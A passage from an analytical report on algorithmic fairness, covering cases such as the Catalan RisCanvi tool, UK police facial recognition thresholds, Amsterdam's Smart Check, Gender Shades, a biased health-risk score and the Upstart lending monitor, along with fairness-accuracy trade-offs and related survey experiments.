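| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| New model, before the search | 64.6% | 70.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest risk from the pool | 71.2% | 70.6% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Retraining on more and better-labelled records had already reduced the largest gap to about 6 points. The search made more difference on the training records, where the new model had a gap of 30 points in false positive rates, but most of that gap was absent in 2019 even without the search. Small groups add further uncertainty. If women made up the same share of releases in 2019 as in the whole dataset, only about 70 women were released that year.

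RisCanvi also shows that plain accuracy can be a poor headline metric. Of the people released in 2019, 29 per cent reoffended, so a tool that predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been 71 per cent accurate. RisCanvi was barely more accurate than that, and missed 84 per cent of those who reoffended. A developer who compared it with the new model on accuracy alone would have kept RisCanvi.

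Multiplicity is also a problem for individuals, because a person's result may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to choose. All 78 models in the pool agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the inmates, and two models picked at random agreed about a given inmate 91 per cent of the time. For the inmates on whom the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose the lowest-risk rule, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The rule raised the new model's false negative rate from 17 to 31 per cent, so it would shift some of the risk to the public.

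### Looking for better data instead of another model

The Catalan result and evidence from public programmes both suggest that a search confined to one dataset may miss a larger opportunity to improve fairness. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) challenges the belief that accuracy and fairness necessarily conflict, but its improvements came from adjusting a chosen model's selections by group. As mentioned earlier, simply picking a fairer model from those already trained greatly reduced precision in one such programme.

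The largest study of better data concerns property tax in the United States. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. Suppose one home is worth $100,000 and another $300,000. An assessor who knows little about either will value both closer to the average, perhaps at $150,000 and $250,000. With a 1 per cent tax, the first owner pays 1.5 per cent of the home's true value and the second pays 0.83 per cent. The lack of information both makes the assessments inaccurate and shifts the tax burden towards owners of cheaper homes.

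Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax assessments using 26 million sales in 2,844 counties. In 98 per cent of counties, owners of cheaper homes paid a disproportionate share of the tax. For each of 2,059 counties, the researchers built two simple models, one using three facts about each property and the other using every available fact. Using every fact instead of three significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in all but one. In a second test, they added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau to the assessments that 1,619 counties actually use. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties and improved together in 229 of them.

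These counts leave out the counties with no clear change, which were the majority in both tests. Fairness here means proportional tax bills, not equal error rates between groups. Still, the mechanism resembles the new feature in the loan example, which raised both group B's accuracy and its true positive rate. More accurate assessments do not always make taxes fairer. Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments more often than owners of cheap homes, and in Cook County, Illinois, they do so at four times the rate. A successful appeal makes assessments more accurate by correcting a real error, but it shifts the tax burden further towards owners of cheaper homes.

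### What a search can miss

A firm accused of using an unnecessarily discriminatory model might reply that any fairer model would be less accurate. Laufer and colleagues calculated when arithmetic alone would make this true. In the loan example, a perfect model would approve 540 people in group A and 360 in group B. Changing 180 of its decisions would equalise the selection rates and leave 1,820 of 2,000 correct. A lender could therefore claim that equalising selection rates must reduce accuracy only if its model were more than 91 per cent accurate. This lender's model is 71 per cent accurate.

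That result rules out a bad defence but does not show that a fairer model is available, because the calculation allows decisions that depend on who will actually repay, which no lender knows. If the scores in the loan example contain everything the lender can learn from its data, every other rule is less accurate. To find a fairer rule, the lender would have to accept some loss of accuracy or add a new feature.

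Finding the fairest model can also be computationally hard. A model that may not use group membership must treat everyone with the same file alike, and the mix of groups differs from one type of file to another. The developer has to choose which types to approve so that the differences between groups cancel out. Laufer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also prove that a firm with full knowledge of the population could get as close to the best answer as it liked in reasonable time. The difficulty would then be little problem for the firm, provided the law ignored trivial improvements.

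The limits are more serious for real firms, which have only samples. A rule that approved only those past applicants who repaid, but approved every new applicant, would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have equal selection rates on the new data, yet it would be worthless. Flexible models can do something similar less obviously, so good results on existing records are not enough to show that an alternative is better. Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future cases and significantly less unequal.

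Even an honest search often fails to pick the fairest model. On census data, the model that looked fairest on held-out records was also the fairest of 100 candidates on test records in 30 to 73 per cent of runs, depending on the method. On the German credit data, this happened in no more than 2 per cent of runs, about the same as picking at random. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that later prove fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing firms for considering and rejecting such a model. Firms could also misuse this randomness by reporting only the results that suit them.

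### Deciding when to stop

Since another model might always be fairer, a firm needs a reason to stop looking. Hays and colleagues compare the cost of training one more model with the value of the improvement it is likely to bring. The firm does not know how the gaps of future models will be distributed, but it can limit two quantities. The gap cannot fall by more than its present size, and the chance of beating the best model so far shrinks as the search goes on. After t models, the expected improvement from one more is at most

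smallest gap so far × [1 − ((t − 1) / α + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))]

for any t above 1. Here α is the risk of error the firm accepts over the whole search. With α at 5 per cent and a smallest gap of 10 points, the bound falls as follows.

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next is fairer | Highest expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
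| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

If an improvement of less than half a point would not repay the cost of another model, this firm could stop after about 160 models and show the calculation to a court or regulator. The guarantee holds even if the firm decides whether to continue after seeing each model's results, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. Because the firm measures gaps on limited data, luck can make a model's gap look better than it is. The guarantee also assumes that this effect does not grow so much among models with better measured gaps that it reverses their real order.

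The bound is conservative, so the rule typically trained tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data and with logistic regression. In the experiments, the true expected improvement had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point within about 60 models for every dataset and method, and sometimes within fewer than 10. The extra models added little expense because each cost about $0.00004 to train, but commercial models are trained on far larger datasets and cost more.

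A firm that passes this test has shown only that repeating the same training procedure is no longer worthwhile. The Catalan and property-tax studies suggest that spending the money on labels or features might help more, but the test does not measure that benefit.

### The American duty to consider alternatives

American discrimination law gives firms a reason to search for a fairer model even when no customer asks for one. Disparate-impact claims can arise in employment, housing and credit, though the legal basis is less secure for credit. Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists matters only at the last stage of such a case, after the firm has justified its practice. Courts usually compare selection rates, so a model that passes that comparison may still have unequal error rates.

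There is little guidance on this stage. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun note that courts in lending cases have rarely reached it and that regulators' cases usually settle first. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has also changed its position on cost. In 2020, it stressed that an alternative must not impose materially greater costs on a firm, but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule an alternative out. The online lender Upstart and its outside monitor also disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must give up.

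Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that firms should have to search for less discriminatory models before they deploy one. If many equally accurate models exist and some have smaller disparities, a firm cannot defend its choice in the usual way, by saying that an accurate model required the disparity. The firm also controls the data and the training, so it can search far more easily than a rejected applicant who has seen neither. They therefore propose requiring firms to make a reasonable search, but not to find the fairest model possible.

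Critics object that nobody has said where such a search should end, and some doubt that it would reduce disparities by a meaningful amount. The stopping rule largely resolves the first objection for retraining, though not for a search for new data or features. Evidence on the second is mixed, since retraining narrowed gaps on the census data but did not reliably narrow them on the German data. But trying usually took few resources, which favours a modest duty to search even where success is uncertain.

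Another objection is that two models can look identical during development, and data from actual applicants may later show that the one the firm rejected would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court deciding whether the firm did wrong should rely on what the firm could have known before deployment. A court deciding what the firm should do next has good reason to use the newer data as well. Lawyers also disagree about how far a firm may use race or sex to guide a search. Comparing finished models by group is less exposed to legal challenge than training a model to close the gap, but it is also less effective.

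### After the federal retreat

Federal agencies have moved away from the disparate-impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281 directs them to make enforcing it a low priority. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had earlier urged lenders to look for less discriminatory models, issued a rule withdrawing its support for disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Before that rule, Dai and colleagues argued that the executive order had left the written law and the threat of liability in place.

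The strength of federal disparate-impact claims depends on the field. In employment, Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act, so they remain in the law even if an agency declines to enforce them. In housing, which includes mortgages, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The claims are weakest in credit, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. They rested on lower-court decisions and on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's earlier reading of the act. A lender that offers only car loans or credit cards therefore has much less reason to fear a federal claim than one that offers mortgages.

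State law still applies when federal enforcement changes, so it can fill part of the gap. In January 2025, New Jersey's attorney general issued guidance on how the state's Law Against Discrimination applies to algorithms. Laufer and colleagues list it among the official statements that firms should look for less discriminatory alternatives during development. A national lender that stopped searching could therefore still have to defend its model in New Jersey.

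## What happened to deployed systems after an audit

An organisation that finds unequal error rates in a system it already uses has more to lose by acting on them than a developer who is still choosing a model, because its staff may depend on the system's output and a fairer setting may produce less of it. British police leaders changed a setting on their face-search software after an audit, then changed it back about a month later.

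### The test of UK police face search

UK police can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and lists the closest ones that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

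A wrong match mainly harms someone other than the person police are looking for. If the suspect has no photograph in the database, everyone the search returns is the wrong person, and any of them could come under suspicion. Most wrong matches have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture, so a high false positive rate in searches for Black women mainly harms other Black women whose photographs police hold.

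The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that it used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. Here the true positive rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that returned the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone absent from the database that returned anyone.

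| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

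With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and it did almost perfectly in every group. That figure alone doesn't reveal the inequality, which appears only when the software has to return no match for a person who is not in the database, because wrong matches tend to score higher for some groups than for others.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives but missed more people. It found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 87 per cent of the Black volunteers. Gaps in missed matches and gaps in false positives are not equally serious, because a missed match hurts the investigation and the victim, while a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion. The best compromise in the table is probably 0.85. At that threshold, the true positive rates for Black and white people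 were almost identical, at about 97 per cent, and the remaining differences in false positives were too small for the laboratory to test.

Separate thresholds for each race would have done nearly as well. With a threshold of 0.85 for Black people and 0.8 for white people, the gap in false positive rates would have been 0.6 percentage points instead of 5.5, and the true positive rates would have been 97 and 99 per cent. But to apply them, police would first have had to classify every unknown suspect by race.

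Press reports said that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women at some settings. The comparison comes from wrong-match rates of 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for white women at a threshold of 0.8. The gap is much larger than chance would explain, but the ratio is imprecise because the lower rate is based on a handful of errors and the higher one on 60 women. The rates in real use are also likely to differ from those in the test, because the police database is about a hundred times as large as the test one, which gives each search far more chances of a wrong match at the same threshold.

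Who appears on the lists also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales, about 1 per cent of whom were Black women and 69 per cent white men. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women then made up 9 per cent of the wrong people at the top of the list and white men 29 per cent. When each group was searched for equally often, Black women's share was 37 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the bias in the software. This is true of the make-up of the lists, but the choice does not change the chance that a search for a particular Black woman returns somebody else.

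### A higher threshold for about a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which, according to the documents, greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

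The complaint would be strong if most of the lost matches had been correct, but the published figures do not separate correct matches from false ones. The laboratory's test allows a rough estimate, because raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed about 8 per cent of its correct matches. If the same was true of police photographs, and the number of searches returning a match fell from 56 to 14 in every hundred, then at most about 15 of the original 56 had found the right person, and most of the leads the forces were defending would have been wrong.

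The other possibility is that police photographs are much worse than the volunteers' portraits. A blurred CCTV image lowers the score of a correct match, so a high threshold would discard many real leads. Both explanations are probably partly right. A force could find out by checking how many of the matches that scored between the old and new thresholds later turned out to be correct. A decision to restore a known bias should have been based on that number.

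The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. However, the Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, this true positive rate was 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85. If the Home Office's figure comes from that test, police use a threshold of 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

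The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody has counted the people questioned after a false match. The association of elected police and crime commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said the absence of known harm was due more to luck than to design.

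### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office responded to the audit mainly by buying different software, made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a far better result. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 on this software's scale and no wrong match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in every group. This is the case of perfect prediction, in which error rates can be equal across groups without reducing accuracy.

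Outside that range, the gaps return. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, although the differences by sex and ethnicity fell just short of statistical significance. At 7,727, the true positive rate was 90 per cent for Black women and 95 per cent for Black men. The new software is still an improvement because it has a usable range without errors, but its fairness depends on police staying within that range.

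The volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally of good quality. Poorer pictures will lower the scores of correct matches, and some will probably fall below the threshold of 3,052. Police may be tempted to recover those leads by lowering the threshold into the range where error rates differ between groups, as they did in 2024. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and that the fairness of the service will be monitored. It also says that later changes to the settings are a matter of operational policy for the police.

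The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Even within the safe range, zero false positives in 3,914 searches are compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,300, or higher given that only 401 people supplied the photographs. Some errors are likely at 25,000 searches a month against a much larger database.

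The replacement has also taken a long time. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing early in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could start using the algorithm "from next year", more than two years after police chiefs first heard of the bias. Upgrading the existing software may have been quicker. The police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company had already reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says that the upgrades made the software more accurate and much less biased, but the laboratory tested version 5.5, so its results cannot confirm or refute this.

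### What police inspectors found

Until the new software arrives, human review is the protection against false matches. The Home Office argued in 2025 that bias in the algorithm did not influence investigations, because a trained operator and an investigating officer review every match and look for other evidence. The laboratory had not tested that review, so the argument rested on training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how the review worked in practice.

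The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the checks were unreliable. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes a passage saying that some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases relying on a match led to inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

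They did not find that this was common. But the cases undermine the reason for tolerating the lower threshold, because the people most likely to be falsely matched are also most at risk from an officer who treats a match as proof. Poor record-keeping makes the damage hard to measure. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, says that police do not always log their searches. It attributes to the inspectorate a count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, which agrees with the Home Office's monthly figure, and says that 74 per cent of them returned a possible match. That is higher than both the 14 per cent under the higher threshold and the 56 per cent before it, though the two sets of figures may count matches differently.

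A week before the inspectors' findings appeared, the Home Office announced plans for a law requiring independent tests for bias, and for a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The watchdog would matter most if it could also see and challenge the threshold, because the public can learn little from a test of several settings while the one in use is secret.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

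Amsterdam audited Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, before fully deploying it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly followed the model's development. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, sex and age. The first audit still found that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

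The developers responded by reweighting the training records, which weakens the link between group and outcome in the data. The gap narrowed sharply in tests on past cases, and the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, the bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and women too. The city ended the project later that year.

A large difference between the training data and the real applicants may help explain what went wrong. More than half of the past investigations were positive, because caseworkers had investigated people they already suspected. Among real applicants, only about 7 per cent were flagged. A lower base rate alone makes a smaller share of a model's flags correct. For example, if a model has a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent, 71 per cent of its flags are right when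 55 per cent of cases are positive, but only 13 per cent are right when 7 per cent of cases are positive.

But a lower base rate alone cannot reverse a gap in false positive rates, because each group's rate is calculated only from people who did nothing to warrant investigation. For the gap to reverse, those people must have differed between the old investigations and the new applications. Caseworkers' habits could produce such a difference. In the invented example below, which includes only people whose applications are in order, the model flags everyone who has lived at several addresses, and caseworkers used to treat that as a warning sign only in non-Dutch applicants.

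| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, with several addresses | 200 | 200 |
| Past investigations of people with several addresses | 20 | 60 |
| Past investigations of everyone else | 80 | 80 |
| False positive rate in past investigations | 20% | 43% |
| False positive rate among all applicants | 20% | 20% |

The model treats both groups alike, yet an audit of the past investigations shows a gap of 23 points. If the developers then corrected the model so that it flagged only 28 of the 60 non-Dutch people with several addresses, both rates in the old data would be 20 per cent. Among all applicants, however, the corrected model would wrongly flag 20 per cent of the Dutch group and 9 per cent of the non-Dutch group. The gap in the old data did not reflect a real bias, so correcting for it would bias the model against the Dutch group. Smart Check could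 not use nationality directly, so reweighting would have had to work through features associated with it, but the error would be in the same direction.

The threshold may also have contributed. A model that flags a few per cent of applicants uses a different part of the score range from one tested on data where half the cases are positive, and a gap that reweighting closes at one threshold can reappear at another. Chance is a third possibility. Every 1,000 applications would produce about 70 flags. If half of those were wrong and the two groups were the same size, the comparison would rest on 35 wrongly flagged people. Even with an unbiased model, they would split between the groups at least as unevenly as 22 to 13 about one time in six.

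These explanations call for different remedies. A city that suspected the problem came from how past cases were selected could investigate a random sample of applications and retrain the model on the results. That would put some people through an investigation only to improve the model, which is a lot to ask of welfare applicants. Amsterdam's pilot at least revealed the problem before the model was in full use, which the tests on past cases could not have done.

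### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

Reducing one disparity does not always increase another, although the journalists who investigated Smart Check concluded from it that this must always happen. The impossibility theorems imply something close to their conclusion, but only under conditions that many real models do not meet. In the earlier case from the loan example where the first model refused all 100 group B applicants who score 0.6, approving those applicants narrows every gap.

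| Gap between groups A and B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50 points | 40 points |
| True positive rate | 56 points | 39 points |
| False positive rate | 36 points | 30 points |
| Precision | 10 points | 0 points |

The theorems do not forbid this, because they rule out only the combination in which all the gaps are zero.

The claim is more plausible once precision is equal, because if the lender then lowers group B's threshold, the gaps in error rates narrow but a gap in precision opens. Even then, better information can help. With the new feature that splits the group B applicants who score 0.4, the gap falls to 10 points in true positive rates, 23 in false positive rates and 25 in selection rates, while precision stays at 70 per cent in both groups. A developer has to trade one disparity for another only when neither a better model nor better data is available.

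No theorem implies that improving fairness by nationality must reduce fairness by sex. Correcting for one attribute can easily widen the gap on the other if nobody checks, but constrained training can limit both gaps at once. Amsterdam's experience supports the narrower warning that a correction should be tested for every group of concern and on the people the model will be used to assess.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

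Commercial face-analysis software is a real case of several gaps narrowing together. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* audited products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. It tested them on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products had error rates below 1 per cent on lighter-skinned men but did badly on darker-skinned women.

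In *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within about seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| | Overall error, first audit | Overall error, follow-up | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
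|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6% | 0.5% | 21% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 10% | 1.6% | 35% | 4% |
| IBM | 12% | 4% | 35% | 17% |
| Amazon | | 9% | | 31% |
| Kairos | | 7% | | 23% |

The companies could make their products more equal without losing accuracy, because the first versions were far from the best possible. Microsoft's overall error fell by nearly six percentage points, and roughly four of those came from its improvement for darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the photographs.

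Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough comparison group. Their results in the follow-up resembled those of the other three before the first audit, which suggests that the technology had not improved everywhere. The comparison is weaker because nobody tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The follow-up also used the same photographs as the original audit, and a company that knew how it would be judged could have concentrated on similar faces. The results are good evidence that the audited products improved on this test, but weaker evidence of how well they would perform on other pictures of darker-skinned women.

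### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited one widely used score, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8.

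This is a real case like the earlier example, in which a hospital uses spending as a stand-in for need. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a group audit against recorded costs would have found no problem. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they got lower scores at equal need.

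Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target. They trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, using the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group with the first target and 27 per cent with the second. Separate thresholds or reweighting would not have dealt with the cause, because both would still have treated cost as the correct target.

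The score's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. Among patients with the same scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. That is a large reduction for a change that needed no new features, but it was measured by recalculating scores on old records. Whether more Black patients got help would depend on which hospitals adopted the new version and how they used it.

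The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target because it counts only diagnosed illnesses, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. A developer who changes the target has to argue that the new one is closer to the programme's purpose, and cannot establish this from error rates.

### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

The audit of the online lender Upstart ended in a dispute about what counts as equal accuracy. Upstart's model took education into account. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, compared offers for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. It found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense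 Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending independently. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

The monitor looked for less discriminatory alternatives to Upstart's model, but by the final report the monitor and the company could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up for one. Over many loans, even a small loss of accuracy costs money, partly through defaults that also hurt borrowers. But if a lender may reject any alternative that scores slightly lower, the search is nearly pointless, because the model in use was chosen for having the highest score.

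A statistical standard is a partial solution. If two models differ by less than chance would produce on a new sample of borrowers, the lender has no good evidence that its own is better. But this tolerance shrinks as the data grow. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, it is only about 0.04 percentage points on a million records. A large lender could therefore show that a trivial difference was real and reject the alternative for that reason. Someone would still have to specify how large a difference matters to the business, preferably in money and before seeing the candidate models.

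### Whether the audits caused the changes

The link between audit and response is clearest for the British police. In their own documents, they connect the higher threshold to the test results and its reversal to complaints about lost leads. The purchase of new software is harder to attribute to the audit. The Home Office presents it as a response to the findings, but it also needed an algorithm for the new national face-matching service it was building. The timing of the improvements after *Gender Shades* is consistent with a response to the audit, and publicity probably added pressure, but companies in a fast-moving field release new versions anyway.

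Organizations were least resistant to changes that also improved the product or brought it closer to its purpose. The face-analysis companies reduced their overall error, and the health score's new target still let hospitals rank patients. Police had to accept fewer leads and Upstart had to accept a less accurate model, and both resisted. Amsterdam could stop its model more easily because it was still a pilot and the city had little invested in it. Five cases are far too few to establish this pattern, but it would be worth testing.

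All five cases are known because somebody published the audit or obtained the documents. The police reversal stayed out of the news for more than a year and might never have emerged without journalists. An organisation that audits its model privately leaves no public record, whether it corrects a gap or ignores it. The known cases could make audits look either more or less effective than they usually are. A fair estimate would need a list of audits drawn up before anyone knew the results, with a record of what each organisation did next.

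## Surveys, choice experiments and compliance records

After complaints that leads were being lost, British police chiefs gave up a fairer threshold and restored a biased one that produced more leads. Few such decisions become public. Researchers can run experiments that give hundreds of volunteers a similar choice and vary its terms, but the volunteers have nothing at stake. Interviews and compliance records cover people with clients, budgets and legal risks, but researchers learn less from them about why those people act as they do.

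### Choosing between a fairer and a more profitable model

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) presented the choice as an investment game. In each of 48 rounds, participants saw the past returns of two models and picked one to invest with. The fair model paid men and women the same, while the biased model paid more on average but favoured one sex. The fair model might return 50 per cent to everyone, and the biased one 40 per cent to men and 80 per cent to women. The researchers told participants that more accurate models earned higher returns, so the average return served as the overall score. Fairness meant equal returns, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal error rates.

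After exclusions, the first experiment had 1,326 participants, all in the United States. Women chose the fair model 49 per cent of the time and men 36 per cent.

| Who the money was for, and whom the biased model favoured | Men choosing the fair model | Women choosing the fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, own sex favoured | 17% | 26% |
| Themselves, other sex favoured | 50% | 69% |
| A client, participant's own sex favoured | 35% | 42% |
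| A client, other sex favoured | 42% | 58% |

The high figures in the second row are weak evidence that participants cared about fairness, because in many of those rounds the fair model also paid them more. When participants invested for a client whose sex they did not know, they no longer had that financial motive, and 38 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women chose the fair model.

In the first experiment, the display format also affected people's choices. Participants chose the fair model 50 per cent of the time when they read the returns as text and 35 per cent when they saw a bar chart. A second experiment, with 410 people and several versions of each format, did not reproduce this difference, as the figures were 41 per cent for text and 43 per cent for charts. Gaba and colleagues say that the two experiments are not comparable, because the second used only two sizes of gap. Even so,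 a designer could not count on text to make people choose more fairly. The paper reports the small reversal as highly significant, but the test treated repeated resamples of the same answers as separate observations, which makes small differences look far more certain than they are.

The size of the gap had a much larger effect. In the second experiment the fair model always returned 50 per cent and the biased one averaged 60. When the biased model paid one sex 35 per cent and the other 85, participants chose the fair model 58 per cent of the time. When it paid 55 and 65, they chose the fair model 26 per cent of the time. In that second case the fair model paid both sexes less, so choosing it was levelling down. Some participants may have wanted equality even if both sexes received less, but others may have thought equal returns were safer, a reason people gave in the first experiment.

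A third experiment, with 209 people, added a one-line warning that a model was unfair to a specific gender. Without the warning, participants chose the fair model 38 per cent of the time. That share rose to 54 per cent when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25 per cent when it was wrongly placed on the fair model, although the chart still showed that the fair model paid men and women the same. An auditor's verdict may influence a choice more than the figures behind it, whether or not the verdict is right.

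All participants received the same pay whatever they chose, so nobody gave up money for fairness. The game can show how people respond to a change in the gap or the label, but it is poor evidence of how many would accept a real loss.

### Which imperfect model the public prefers

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked about a choice closer to the COMPAS dispute. They recruited 502 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described models that would help a city decide whom to release on bail. Each participant compared two models, each of which was equal between Black and white defendants on one property and unequal on another. The four properties were accuracy, the rate of mistaken bail refusals, the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model used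 race.

Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. The difference was statistically significant, but a substantial minority strongly preferred equal accuracy. Some participants may have chosen the model with equal false positive rates because it looked more accurate. It was right 79 per cent of the time in one group and 53 per cent in the other, a simple average of 66 per cent, while the model with equal accuracy was right 61 per cent of the time in both.

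About 84 people judged each of the six pairs of properties, and only about 42 saw each version with a given racial group at a disadvantage. Harrison and colleagues found no significant effect of which group was disadvantaged, but samples this small could easily miss one. They note that Srivastava and colleagues, using a different method, had earlier found that people preferred demographic parity. In another study they cite, support for letting a model use race rose from 17 to 42 per cent when participants learned that this would make the model more accurate.

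In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked directly how much overall accuracy people would give up, which neither of these experiments did. They recruited 777 Americans in 2025 and assigned each to one scenario: health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Those who received the question about fairness and accuracy had four options, ranging from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Preferences depended heavily on the scenario, and participants were willing to accept some bias to get the outcome they wanted.

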